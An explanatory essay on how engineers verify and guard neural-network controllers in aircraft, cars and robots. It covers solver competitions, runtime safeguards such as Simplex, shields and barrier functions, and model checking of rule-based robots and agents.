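
Nobody rejected the networks because of the 35 refutations in the second row. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" a poor score even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers decided this was acceptable. Verification had worked, but it exposed a failure of validation, because the system did not need to meet the requirement.

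An authority can know from these proofs that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in the specified range of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, even though none of the proofs explains why a network prefers one advisory to another. Assurance of a property like this one doesn't require an explanation, contrary to Winfield's assumption that assurance does.

Solvers have become much better since then. In the 2026 edition of an annual competition, three solvers answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with just under two minutes allowed for each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The answers comprised 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and many took only a few seconds. Some of the gain comes from better hardware rather than better methods.

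A proof covers only one set of weights, but at this speed a developer can rerun the same 186 questions on each retrained version in an afternoon. Rerunning them would not help with a network like NASA's, which kept learning in flight.

### From good advice to avoiding a collision

The ten requirements apply to individual pieces of advice, and good advice at each moment doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other. Suppose a drone meets an intruder head-on and could reasonably turn either way. If the network advises left, then right, then left again, each piece of advice could satisfy the requirements while the drone flies almost straight ahead.

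To rule this out, engineers have to check the whole control loop, in which the network gives advice, the aircraft moves, and the new positions become the network's next input. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer did this in 2019 for networks inspired by ACAS X. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a solver to find every advisory the network could give within each cell. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the process until every encounter had ended. They proved that no collision could happen if there were tight limits on how the aircraft could move, but some encounters became potentially unsafe when they relaxed those limits.

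In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran found encounters in which the original networks of the early ACAS Xu prototype allowed a collision. They started from collisions and worked backwards to see whether the networks' advice could lead to one. They found such cases even under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that followed each advisory instantly, and another aircraft that flew in a straight line. Years of proofs about single advisories had not revealed this because none of the properties was about collisions.

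The result shows how important it is to choose the right property to prove. It does not show that a finished product would be unsafe, because these networks were an early prototype. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since used drone collision avoidance as one of three test cases in a research project on how to approve machine learning.

### How far solvers have come

The competition began in 2020, and according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and properties became larger and more complex every year up to 2022. The main part of the 2026 edition had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, answered 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the sets.

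| Task of the network | Number of weights | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a drone (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
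| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify large photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, though some of them let only a single pixel vary. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, but their attention mechanism multiplies varying quantities together, which straight lines approximate poorly. Their designers had already simplified them to two or three layers to make them easier for the solvers, and a commercial language model is millions of times larger.

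The 94% is also not a forecast of success on a new network. Almost a third of the questions concern tiny networks that classify sentences, and the winner answered all 1,080 of those. The teams voted on which sets of questions to include in the main part of the competition. On the other hand, some designers removed easy questions beforehand, and many questions had a time limit of 100 seconds or less.

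Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One set in the competition uses image classifiers trained this way, and the property to be proved is that the answer stays correct when every colour value in the photograph changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. One of these networks classifies 57% of its test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the property for 35%. For changes of up to 2 steps, the figures for a similar network are 84% and 66%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of the same photographs correctly, but without such a guarantee.

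### When a proof is wrong

Solvers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 solvers in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, a category that includes missing or invalid counterexamples. The winner had one incorrect answer, nnenum had 58, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

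Anyone can expose an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is more dangerous, and the organisers can catch it only if they know the right answer or another solver finds a valid counterexample. They therefore include questions with known answers. Some are logical formulas turned into networks, and others have counterexamples that the designers hid where the usual search methods rarely find them.

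The transformer questions have no such protection. The solver ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. But the designers had removed the photographs for which counterexamples were easy to find, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere and settled only a quarter of the questions about classifying photographs into 100 classes. Its result could be a real advance, but a certifier shouldn't rely on it yet.

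One remedy is for the solver to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues would like to require this eventually. Checkable proofs would also reduce the need to trust whoever wrote the solver. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used an AI coding tool to create Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026, in two months. Few engineers would want to verify its code by reading it, although none of its answers in the main part was marked incorrect.

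Rounding can also make a correct proof fail to hold for the network as it actually runs. Solvers usually work with exact numbers, while the computer in the car or aircraft keeps only a limited number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000, it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 twice and ends with 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1000.8 and rounds up to 1001. Different processors add the numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

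These differences are normally tiny, but solvers search for the inputs where a property only just holds. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited rounding errors to find inputs that violated properties a solver had supposedly proved. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on the error did not guarantee soundness.

Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. If rounding can't change y by more than 0.01, a proof that the exact value stays below 1.49 also shows that the computed value stays below 1.5. They still have to establish the limit on rounding error for the computer that will run the network, which takes work but poses no deep problem.

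### Networks that no general method can verify

The networks discussed so far all take an input of fixed size. For those made of the simple units above, a solver could in principle always reach an answer by trying every on–off pattern, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. For some other networks, no method can always give an answer, even in principle.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds some of its internal values back into itself. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with unlimited precision can imitate any computer program. No method can therefore answer every question about such networks, since one that did would solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved unsolvable.

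Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange reached a similar conclusion in 2025 for transformers that read a whole sequence at once. No general method can decide whether any input produces a given kind of output in the idealised versions that theorists commonly study. The question becomes decidable for transformers that, like real ones, store each number in a fixed number of digits, but some cases are still provably harder than any NP-complete problem.

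Mathematicians also don't know whether there is a general method for proving properties of networks whose units follow smooth curves, such as the sigmoid, instead of bending at zero. Omri Isac and colleagues showed in 2023 that this question amounts to an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Solvers do prove particular properties of such networks by enclosing the curves between straight lines.

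The impossibility proofs depend on unlimited precision or unlimited sequences, so they don't apply to a driverless car, whose computer has finite memory and whose camera network takes images of a fixed size. However, they rule out a universal solver for the idealised networks, and they suggest that verifying systems that read very long sequences will still take a lot of computation.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian

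For the camera network, the greatest difficulty is specifying what the solver should prove. To prove that the network detects every pedestrian, the engineers need a formula that determines from the brightness of each pixel whether an image contains a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is why developers trained a network. If someone did write it, the car could use it instead of the network.

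ACAS Xu doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "directly ahead" is a range of angles. The networks that predict the life of an aircraft part don't have it either. Their requirements include an expected range of predictions for given sensor readings, and the leading solvers settled every question about them.

For images, researchers usually replace the property they want with one they can write down, called local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and ask whether the network's answer stays the same for every image close to it. If x is the original and x′ the altered image, the requirement is

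if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, the network gives x′ the correct label of x

where ε is the largest change allowed. This is worth checking. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a photograph from a dashboard camera in which changing one pixel to green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green.

A proof of local robustness covers a huge number of images but very few of the situations a system could encounter. The transformers in the competition classify pictures with 3,072 colour values, and each value can move up or down by one step out of 255. That allows up to 3 to the power 3,072 images, roughly a 5 followed by 1,465 zeros, which is far more than any test could cover. But to a person they all look like the same photograph. If the pedestrian steps to the left, many pixels change by much more than the proof allows, and it no longer applies. It also doesn't cover a pedestrian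 who isn't in the labelled photographs.

Other researchers describe the changes in physical terms. In one set of problems in the competition, solvers try to prove that a robot that recognises objects indoors will give the same answer when its camera moves. The best solvers proved this for 93 of 100 cases. The movements in the examples are about 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, which is less than a robot's camera moves whenever a motor starts.

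The traffic-sign results are a warning for driverless cars. The networks recognise between 82% and 96% of German road signs, and the properties tested allow each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15 steps. No solver proved any of the 45 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The networks' accuracy, which is the usual measure, did not reveal this weakness. Other networks may do better, because these use an unusual design that restricts most weights to +1 or −1.

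A more ambitious method uses a second network to generate the images. In another set of questions, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces the view from a car with a vehicle at that distance ahead. A separate network estimates the distance from the image. The solver treats the two as one network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. This is nearly the property the braking system's engineers want, and it covers a range of scenes instead of slight changes to one photograph. The best solvers settled 20 of the 21 questions, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12.

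Such a proof holds only for images that the generator can draw. If the generator never learned to draw a lorry with a ladder sticking out at the back, the proof does not cover such a lorry. Tests on real roads are then needed to show that the generator's images match what the camera will see. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that guarantees for deep networks often rest on simplified assumptions or require a lot of computation.

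There is no accepted method for writing the missing definition, although no theorem rules one out. Faster solvers won't supply it, because they can only check a property that somebody has stated. For a network with a few physical inputs, engineers can often state what they need and get a proof within minutes. For a network that recognises pedestrians, they can currently prove that its output is stable under small changes to particular images, but they still need tests to find out how often it is right.

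## Can a simple, verified safeguard make an opaque network safe to use?

In runtime assurance, engineers let a neural network drive a car but add a safeguard, a simple component that checks the network's commands and overrides them before the car crosses a limit. Engineers may be able to prove that the car will stop in time even when the network gives a bad command, although nobody can prove that the network will recognise every pedestrian. The safety argument then depends mainly on the safeguard, which is small enough for a reviewer to read.

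The component under supervision can be anything hard to verify, including a person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which takes over a fighter aircraft when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, but the paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely way to certify network controllers in the near term.

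### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, safe controller when the machine gets close to danger. The monitor can also switch back once the machine is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers don't need to do the same job. For example, a network that overtakes and changes lanes can have a fallback that only brakes.

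The engineers have to prove three things:

- There is a *safe set* of states, and the safe controller can keep the machine out of danger from any of them.
- The fallback is always within reach. The machine starts in the safe set, and the safe controller still works if the network's computer crashes.
- The switch comes in time. Whatever the network commands between two checks, the machine is still in the safe set at the second one.

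None of these proofs depends on the network's weights, so they still hold if the developers retrain the network or let it learn on the road. Simplex therefore deals with both of Winfield's obstacles for any danger the monitor can measure.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes take 0.5 seconds to bite and then slow it by 6 m/s², so it needs

0.5 × 15 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres

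The safe set S contains every combination of speed and gap in which the car has room to stop. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write the requirement for an emergency brake as EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in S leads to a state in S.

A guard that waits for the gap to reach 26.25 metres can act too late. If it checks ten times a second, the gap could be 26.3 metres at one check and 24.8 at the next. The network might also accelerate the car between checks. At 3 m/s², the car would cover 1.52 metres before the next check and reach 15.3 m/s, and it would then need 27.16 metres to stop. The guard therefore has to take over when the gap is below about 28.7 metres.

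### Shields

A shield does a similar job for a system that learns by trial and error. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or never happen over a series of steps. A program then works out which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield replaces those actions with safe ones.

A warehouse robot might move 0, 1 or 2 squares per step and be able to change its speed by only one square per step. At speed 2 with no free squares before a wall, it must move at least one more square, so it will hit the wall. The program marks that state as lost. It then looks for states in which every action leads to a lost state, marks those too, and repeats until it finds no more. When the robot has speed 1 and two free squares, speeding up to 2 wouldn't hit anything immediately, but it would lead to the lost state, so the shield forbids it. With three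 free squares, speeding up is safe. If there are other robots, the program allows an action only if the robot can stay safe whatever they do next.

The remaining states form the safe set, and the robot has at least one permitted action in each. The shield checks each action before the robot takes it, so the switch is never late as long as the model accurately describes how the robot moves.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested such a safeguard, called a shield, in several learning tasks. The shielded systems did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every task and learned better in most. According to the paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

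### Control barrier functions

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another, whereas a control barrier function can make smaller corrections. It is a number, h, that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The guard allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h can fall quickly. At the limit, where h is zero, it can't fall at all.

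For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, or d − v/2 − v²/12. Suppose that α is 1 per second and, to keep the sum short, that the brakes respond at once, so the half-second is spare distance. At 15 m/s, the rule limits acceleration to (h − 15)/3:

| Gap (metres) | h (metres) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.75 | 6.25 |
| 41.25 | 15 | 0 |
| 32.25 | 6 | −3 |
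| 26.25 | 0 | −5 |

If the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² when the gap is 60 metres, the guard does not change it. If the gap is 32.25 metres, the guard replaces the command with braking at 3 m/s².

The engineers must also prove that the car always has some permitted command. Full braking always satisfies the rule, because h rises by 3 metres every second while the car brakes at 6 m/s², at any speed. A real guard would need an extra margin for brake delay and the time between checks.

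In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan combine barrier functions with reachability analysis, which calculates where a drone could reach. Their software can supervise a controller that is still learning.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, added safeguards to two small networks. One network, with 769 weights and constants, balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The researchers combined the angles and speeds into an index, which was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region where they calculated a simple controller could still recover. A monitor checked the system every 2 milliseconds and switched to the simple controller when the index passed 1. It returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, to avoid switching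 rapidly back and forth. After a hard push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, but the monitor switched controllers and the pendulum recovered.

The monitor checked the pendulum's current state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledged that a guarantee needs this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They tested the edge of that region in simulation and found no unrecoverable state, but said this was not an absolute guarantee. So even for a pendulum, they had not fully proved that the region was safe or that the monitor would switch in time.

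The other network drove a rover along a 20-metre course through corridors. The guard measured distances with a laser scanner and didn't use the camera. It limited the rover to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s closer in, and stopped it at the innermost limit. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The guard slowed the rover several times, and it reached the end without a collision. But they had made the side limits small to avoid false stops in a corridor 2 metres wide, partly because they assumed the network could never command more than 1 m/s. The attack made that assumption false, so the successful run is weaker evidence for the side limits than for the front ones, which they had tested at about 3 m/s. They reported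 individual runs and gave no failure rate.

### Flight tests

Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which monitors kept an aircraft safe while a network with known kinds of defect steered it along the taxiway. His group at Collins Aerospace has also flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. Verification can show which failures such monitors need to catch. According to Cofer (2023), analysis with a solver showed that a collision-avoidance network from Boeing did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

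*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes plans for testing a network that flies one aircraft near another. Some tests would use a scripted controller in place of the network, so engineers could test the safeguard without waiting for the network to make a mistake. Human pilots would take over if conditions went outside the plan.

The best-known flights of an AI-controlled fighter also had human pilots aboard. According to Edwards Air Force Base, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights that included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Fail-safes were in place and the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight, according to an official video cited by Breaking Defense (2024). The flights show that an AI pilot can stay within limits under supervision, but they are weaker evidence that an automatic guard can replace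 the human supervisor.

### Trusting the network as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the general argument for guards in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They hold that engineers can assure a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely, and that this is infeasible for machine learning. Winfield starts from much the same premise and concludes that engineers should avoid neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby would keep the network but trust it as little as possible, so that engineers need to understand the guard rather than the network.

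Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". They want several layers of protection so that no single failure can cause an accident. Nuclear power stations work this way, with shutdown systems that are simpler than the reactor's normal controls and separate from them.

A safeguard that blocks dangerous commands can make testing much easier. Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the safeguard fails to stop one such command in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. Testers could support the one-in-10,000 figure with about 30,000 staged emergencies.

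The result depends heavily on the guard and the network failing independently. If fog or a dirty lens disables the guard in 1% of the cases where the network goes wrong, a dangerous command gets through about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry's established defence against shared software faults is to use different designs.

### When the guard cannot see the obstacle

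The braking proof assumes that the gap the guard receives does not exceed the real one. Suppose the gap comes from the camera network, which returned 60 metres for an obstacle 42 metres away. If the network overestimates every distance by the same proportion, the guard brakes when the reported gap is 28.7 metres and the real one is 20.1. The car travels 7.5 metres before the brakes take effect, brakes for the remaining 12.6 and hits the obstacle at 8.6 m/s (31 km/h).

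If engineers know how large an error like this can be, they can allow for it with a larger margin. But no margin helps if the network misses the obstacle altogether and reports a clear road. The guard then does nothing, and the car hits the obstacle at 15 m/s. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because its assumption was false.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept this limit in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. They explain that a system needs an accurate model of its surroundings, and that a driverless car gets this model from learned perception, whose accuracy nobody can assure. They therefore distinguish guards that engineers can fully assure from guards that themselves depend on machine learning.

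To stop in time, however, a guard only has to detect that something solid is 28 metres ahead. It doesn't have to recognise the object as the network does, so it doesn't need the missing definition of a pedestrian. The rover's laser scanner measures such distances directly. Auto GCAS has an even easier task, because it can compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception and has the learned and safety components work together, instead of keeping them apart until one has to take over.

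A laser guard can detect spray or steam as a solid object, and it may miss a dark surface that reflects too little light. The camera network has different faults, so the two are less likely to miss the same obstacle.

### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Another kind of monitor tries to notice when the network is seeing something unfamiliar. The network's own confidence is a poor guide, because a network can be very confident and wrong about an image unlike any it has trained on. One alternative compares its internal values, zᵢ, with their usual range on the training images:

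score = Σ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²

where μᵢ is the average of each value and σᵢ its typical spread. Suppose a detector uses two values with averages of 10 and 4 and spreads of 2 and 1. If a new image gives 16 and 1, each is three spreads from its average, and the score is 9 + 9 = 18. If the values are independent and follow a bell curve, only about 1% of familiar images score above 9.2, so the detector flags this one.

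At ten images a second, though, a 1% false-alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour. The engineers could require five suspicious images in a row before the detector raises an alarm, but the car would travel about another 7.5 metres in that time. The detector may also share the network's blind spot. If the network has learned to ignore ladders, a road with a ladder on it may produce the same internal values as an empty road.

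Checking the conditions in which a network operates can be easier than checking the image it receives. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) studied a self-parking car whose emergency brake works only if a network detects the obstacle. They combined measurements of light, fog, rain and speed with what was known about the network to estimate, during the drive, how far to trust the detector. The estimate could show that fog is making the detector unreliable, but not that the detector has missed an unusual object on a clear day.

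They also used simulated drives to learn the limits of safe operation. Those limits need checking too. For the same light, fog and sun, one published rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy.

### Cautious guards

To guarantee that the car stops in time, a guard has to be set for the worst road conditions. On ice, the brakes might manage only 2 m/s², and a car at 15 m/s would need 63.75 metres to stop. If the guard can't detect ice, it must keep that distance all year. To stop within 26.25 metres on ice, the car would have to slow to 9.3 m/s (33 km/h). In traffic, other drivers would keep pulling into the gap, and the guard would brake each time.

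False alarms are also dangerous. Rueß and Burton point out that an emergency brake can cause severe harm if it acts at the wrong time, for example when another car is close behind. Developers therefore have a good reason to make guards less sensitive, but doing so can also be dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the timeline of the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. With the brakes in the earlier example, it could have stopped in about 40 metres, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. But the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then did not brake for another second, because Uber had added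 a delay to reduce false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer was driving.

### Tasks with no safe stop

Simplex works well when the fallback is simple, and stopping is about as simple as a fallback can be. But a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and an aircraft can't stop in midair. Its fallback has to keep it flying and eventually land it, perhaps with failed sensors or in bad weather, and a fallback is harder to verify when it has to do more.

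Sometimes the simple controller can't handle the emergency. NASA's F-15 could return to its conventional controller when the learning network misbehaved, which was safe because the team was only simulating damage. On an aircraft with a badly damaged tail, the conventional controller might lose control. In that case, a guard that switched the network off would make a crash more likely.

Other systems produce answers that no simple program can check. A monitor for the skin-lesion software could refer patients to a specialist if their photographs are blurred. But if the network marks a sharp photograph of a melanoma "no referral", the monitor would have to recognise the melanoma to detect the error. Referring every patient would be safe but would make the software useless.

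## Which autonomous systems can be built without neural networks?

Winfield proposed avoiding opacity by using AI without neural networks, but Winfield and Jirotka didn't list the alternatives. Engineers have several, including robots that follow written rules, controllers whose safety can be derived from the equations of motion, and learning methods whose results a person can read. Researchers have proved useful properties of all of these, mostly for small tasks and nearly always assuming that the sensor readings are correct.

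### Rules that make sense separately

In symbolic AI, a machine reasons over rules or models that people can read. A reviewer who understands every rule can still miss what happens when two of them conflict. Engineers search for such conflicts with a model checker, a program that starts from every permitted initial state and applies every rule and every possible outside event until it reaches no new states. It shows that an event never happens by checking each state, and that an event eventually happens by checking that the system can't loop forever without it.

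Suppose a home robot has to remind someone to take their medicine. It takes one move to get from its dock to the hall and another to get from the hall to the living room, where the person is. The battery holds 3 units and each move uses 1. The robot has two rules:

- If the battery is at 1 unit or less, move towards the dock, or charge if already there.
- If medicine is due and the battery is at 2 units or more, move towards the living room and give the reminder on arrival.

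With a full battery, the robot reaches the living room with 1 unit left and gives the reminder. With 2 units, it never gets there:

| Step | Place | Battery | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dock | 2 | Medicine | Moves to the hall |
| 2 | Hall | 1 | Battery | Moves back to the dock |
| 3 | Dock | 0 | Battery | Charges to 1 |
| 4 | Dock | 1 | Battery | Charges to 2, as at step 1 |

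The robot goes back and forth forever. Its place, its battery level and whether medicine is due can combine in only 24 ways, so a checker would find this loop at once. A tester who charged the battery fully before each trial would never see it. The engineers could make the robot charge until the battery is full, then run the checker again.

A single rule can also conflict with itself. In 2014, Winfield built a robot to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. New Scientist reported that when two were in danger at once, the robot took so long to choose between them in 14 of 33 trials that both fell in.

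### A home robot with 31 rules

Winfield and Jirotka suggested that verifying systems that learn might be tractable, and cited one example of current research. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) checked the decisions of a Care-O-bot, a commercial home robot with an arm and a tray. The robot worked in a three-bedroom house where the University of Hertfordshire had installed more than 50 sensors.

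The robot chose its actions by 31 rules in a database. One rule, for example, lowered the tray if it was raised and empty, and showed a yellow light while the tray was moving. The researchers rewrote the rules in a language for modelling teams of people and machines, and a program translated the result for SPIN, an established model checker. They also modelled the house and its resident from noon to 9 p.m. They checked four properties:

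- If the resident sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the resident sends it to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked whether they want to watch together, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks.
- At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that medicine is due.

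In the simplest model, the resident did one of six things each hour, such as watching television or doing nothing. To make the model more realistic, the researchers recorded a real person living in the house for about four and a half days. They first replayed part of the recording, then let the modelled resident choose freely from the activities in it. In the last version, activities such as having a meal and taking medicine could overlap.

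| What the modelled resident does | States explored per property | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses from 6 options | 302,160–576,317 | 10–18 seconds |
| Repeats 21 recorded hours | 45,272–114,501 | 3–8 seconds |
| Chooses from 26 activities | 1.1–1.3 million | under 2 minutes |
| Chooses from 133 combinations of activities | 4.2–4.6 million | about 14 minutes |

SPIN found no errors in any version, which shows that a checker can handle the rules of a real home robot on a laptop. However, Webster and colleagues assumed that every sensor was accurate, and they did not model how the robot plans a route or avoids obstacles. The first property therefore means only that the robot will eventually register its location as the kitchen, not that it will get there without hitting anyone. The fourth does not establish that the robot tells the resident anything. The researchers described the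 four properties as a small subset of the robot's requirements, enough for a proof of concept.

The robot also had fixed rules and didn't learn, so the study doesn't help with the problem for which Winfield and Jirotka cited it. It is better evidence for their other claim, that developers can avoid the black box problem by not using neural networks.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Longer lists of rules become hard to follow, so some researchers organise a robot's decisions around beliefs and goals. A belief is a stored statement that the program treats as true but that may be wrong, such as "this thruster is broken". A goal is a state the program works towards. A plan sets out what to do when something happens and certain beliefs are stored.

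*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes a rescue robot searching a grid of nine squares for a person. Its goal is to reach a point where it can leave. If it believes that it is at a square, sees nobody there and has other squares left to check, it plans to mark the square empty and move to an unchecked one. The researchers proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the whole area is empty.

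Dennis and colleagues prove properties of the agent's choices. They check that the agent never believes something bad is happening and never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, whereas the usual safety property is that nothing bad ever happens. The checker examines what the program does with every combination of sensor readings it could receive, however unlikely, rather than using a detailed model of the outside world.

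A proof about what the robot does in the world needs added assumptions. If the rescue robot's sensors detect a person exactly when one is in the same square, its motors take it where it believes it has gone, and the person stays still, it will eventually find the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already checked. An advantage of this method is that a certifier can read the assumptions in the theorem, while in a detailed simulation they may be deep in the code.

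The same team tested a larger program, which controlled satellites flying in formation. Each satellite had three thrusters with two fuel lines each, and the program had to switch lines if one broke. The researchers first tried it in simulation, where a second program caused faults, and on physical models in a laboratory. Model checking then revealed situations these tests had missed. In one, a thruster broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre. In another, a repaired thruster broke again. The researchers added plans for both.

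Checking one satellite without faults took 10 seconds and 33 states. When any of the three thrusters could break, checking one property took 79 minutes and 16,609 states. The check of a stronger property, which included repairs, allowed only one thruster to fail because the full problem was too large. These agents had a few dozen possible inputs, far fewer than a car has in traffic. The checks are slow partly because they run on the program itself. Checking a simplified model would be faster, but translating the program into a model could introduce mistakes.

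Researchers still use this approach. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) applied the same programming language and checker to a vehicle. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends both for robots in dangerous places. It also suggests translating the formal properties into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can judge whether the properties match the requirements.

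These agents come closest to what Winfield wanted for accident investigation. If the program keeps a log, an investigator can see its beliefs, its goal and the plan it chose. If the choice was correct but based on a false belief, she has to look at the sensors.

### Proofs from the equations of motion

Model checkers go through states one by one, so they handle continuously varying quantities, such as speed and distance, poorly. A theorem prover works with formulas and can cover infinitely many speeds at once. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the collision-avoidance table for airliners.

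Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal and André Platzer did this for a ground robot in 2013. The robot decides at least once every ε seconds whether it may keep driving. It can brake at b and accelerate at up to A, and no obstacle moves faster than V. If its own speed is v, it may continue only if the gap to the nearest obstacle is more than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Otherwise it brakes. The formula adds the distance the robot could travel if it accelerates until its next decision and then brakes to a stop, and the distance the obstacle could move towards it in that time. The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that remains true throughout. Here, the invariant is that the robot can still stop before anything reaches it. The prover shows that this is true at the start and that neither a decision nor the motion that follows can make it false.

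A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s, with b = 2, A = 1 and ε = 0.1, needs a gap of 1 + 1.5 + 0.53, or about 3 metres, among people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s. If someone runs towards it at 4 m/s, it needs 5.9 metres, so a robot set for walkers will brake too late. The theorem is still correct, because it holds for any value of V, but the engineers set V too low.

The researchers proved that the robot never hits anything while it is moving. Someone can still walk into it once it has stopped, and a robot that never moves would also satisfy this property. They also proved a stronger version, in which the robot leaves other moving things enough room to stop, and versions that allow for limited errors in position and braking. They did not prove that the robot's sensors would detect a person.

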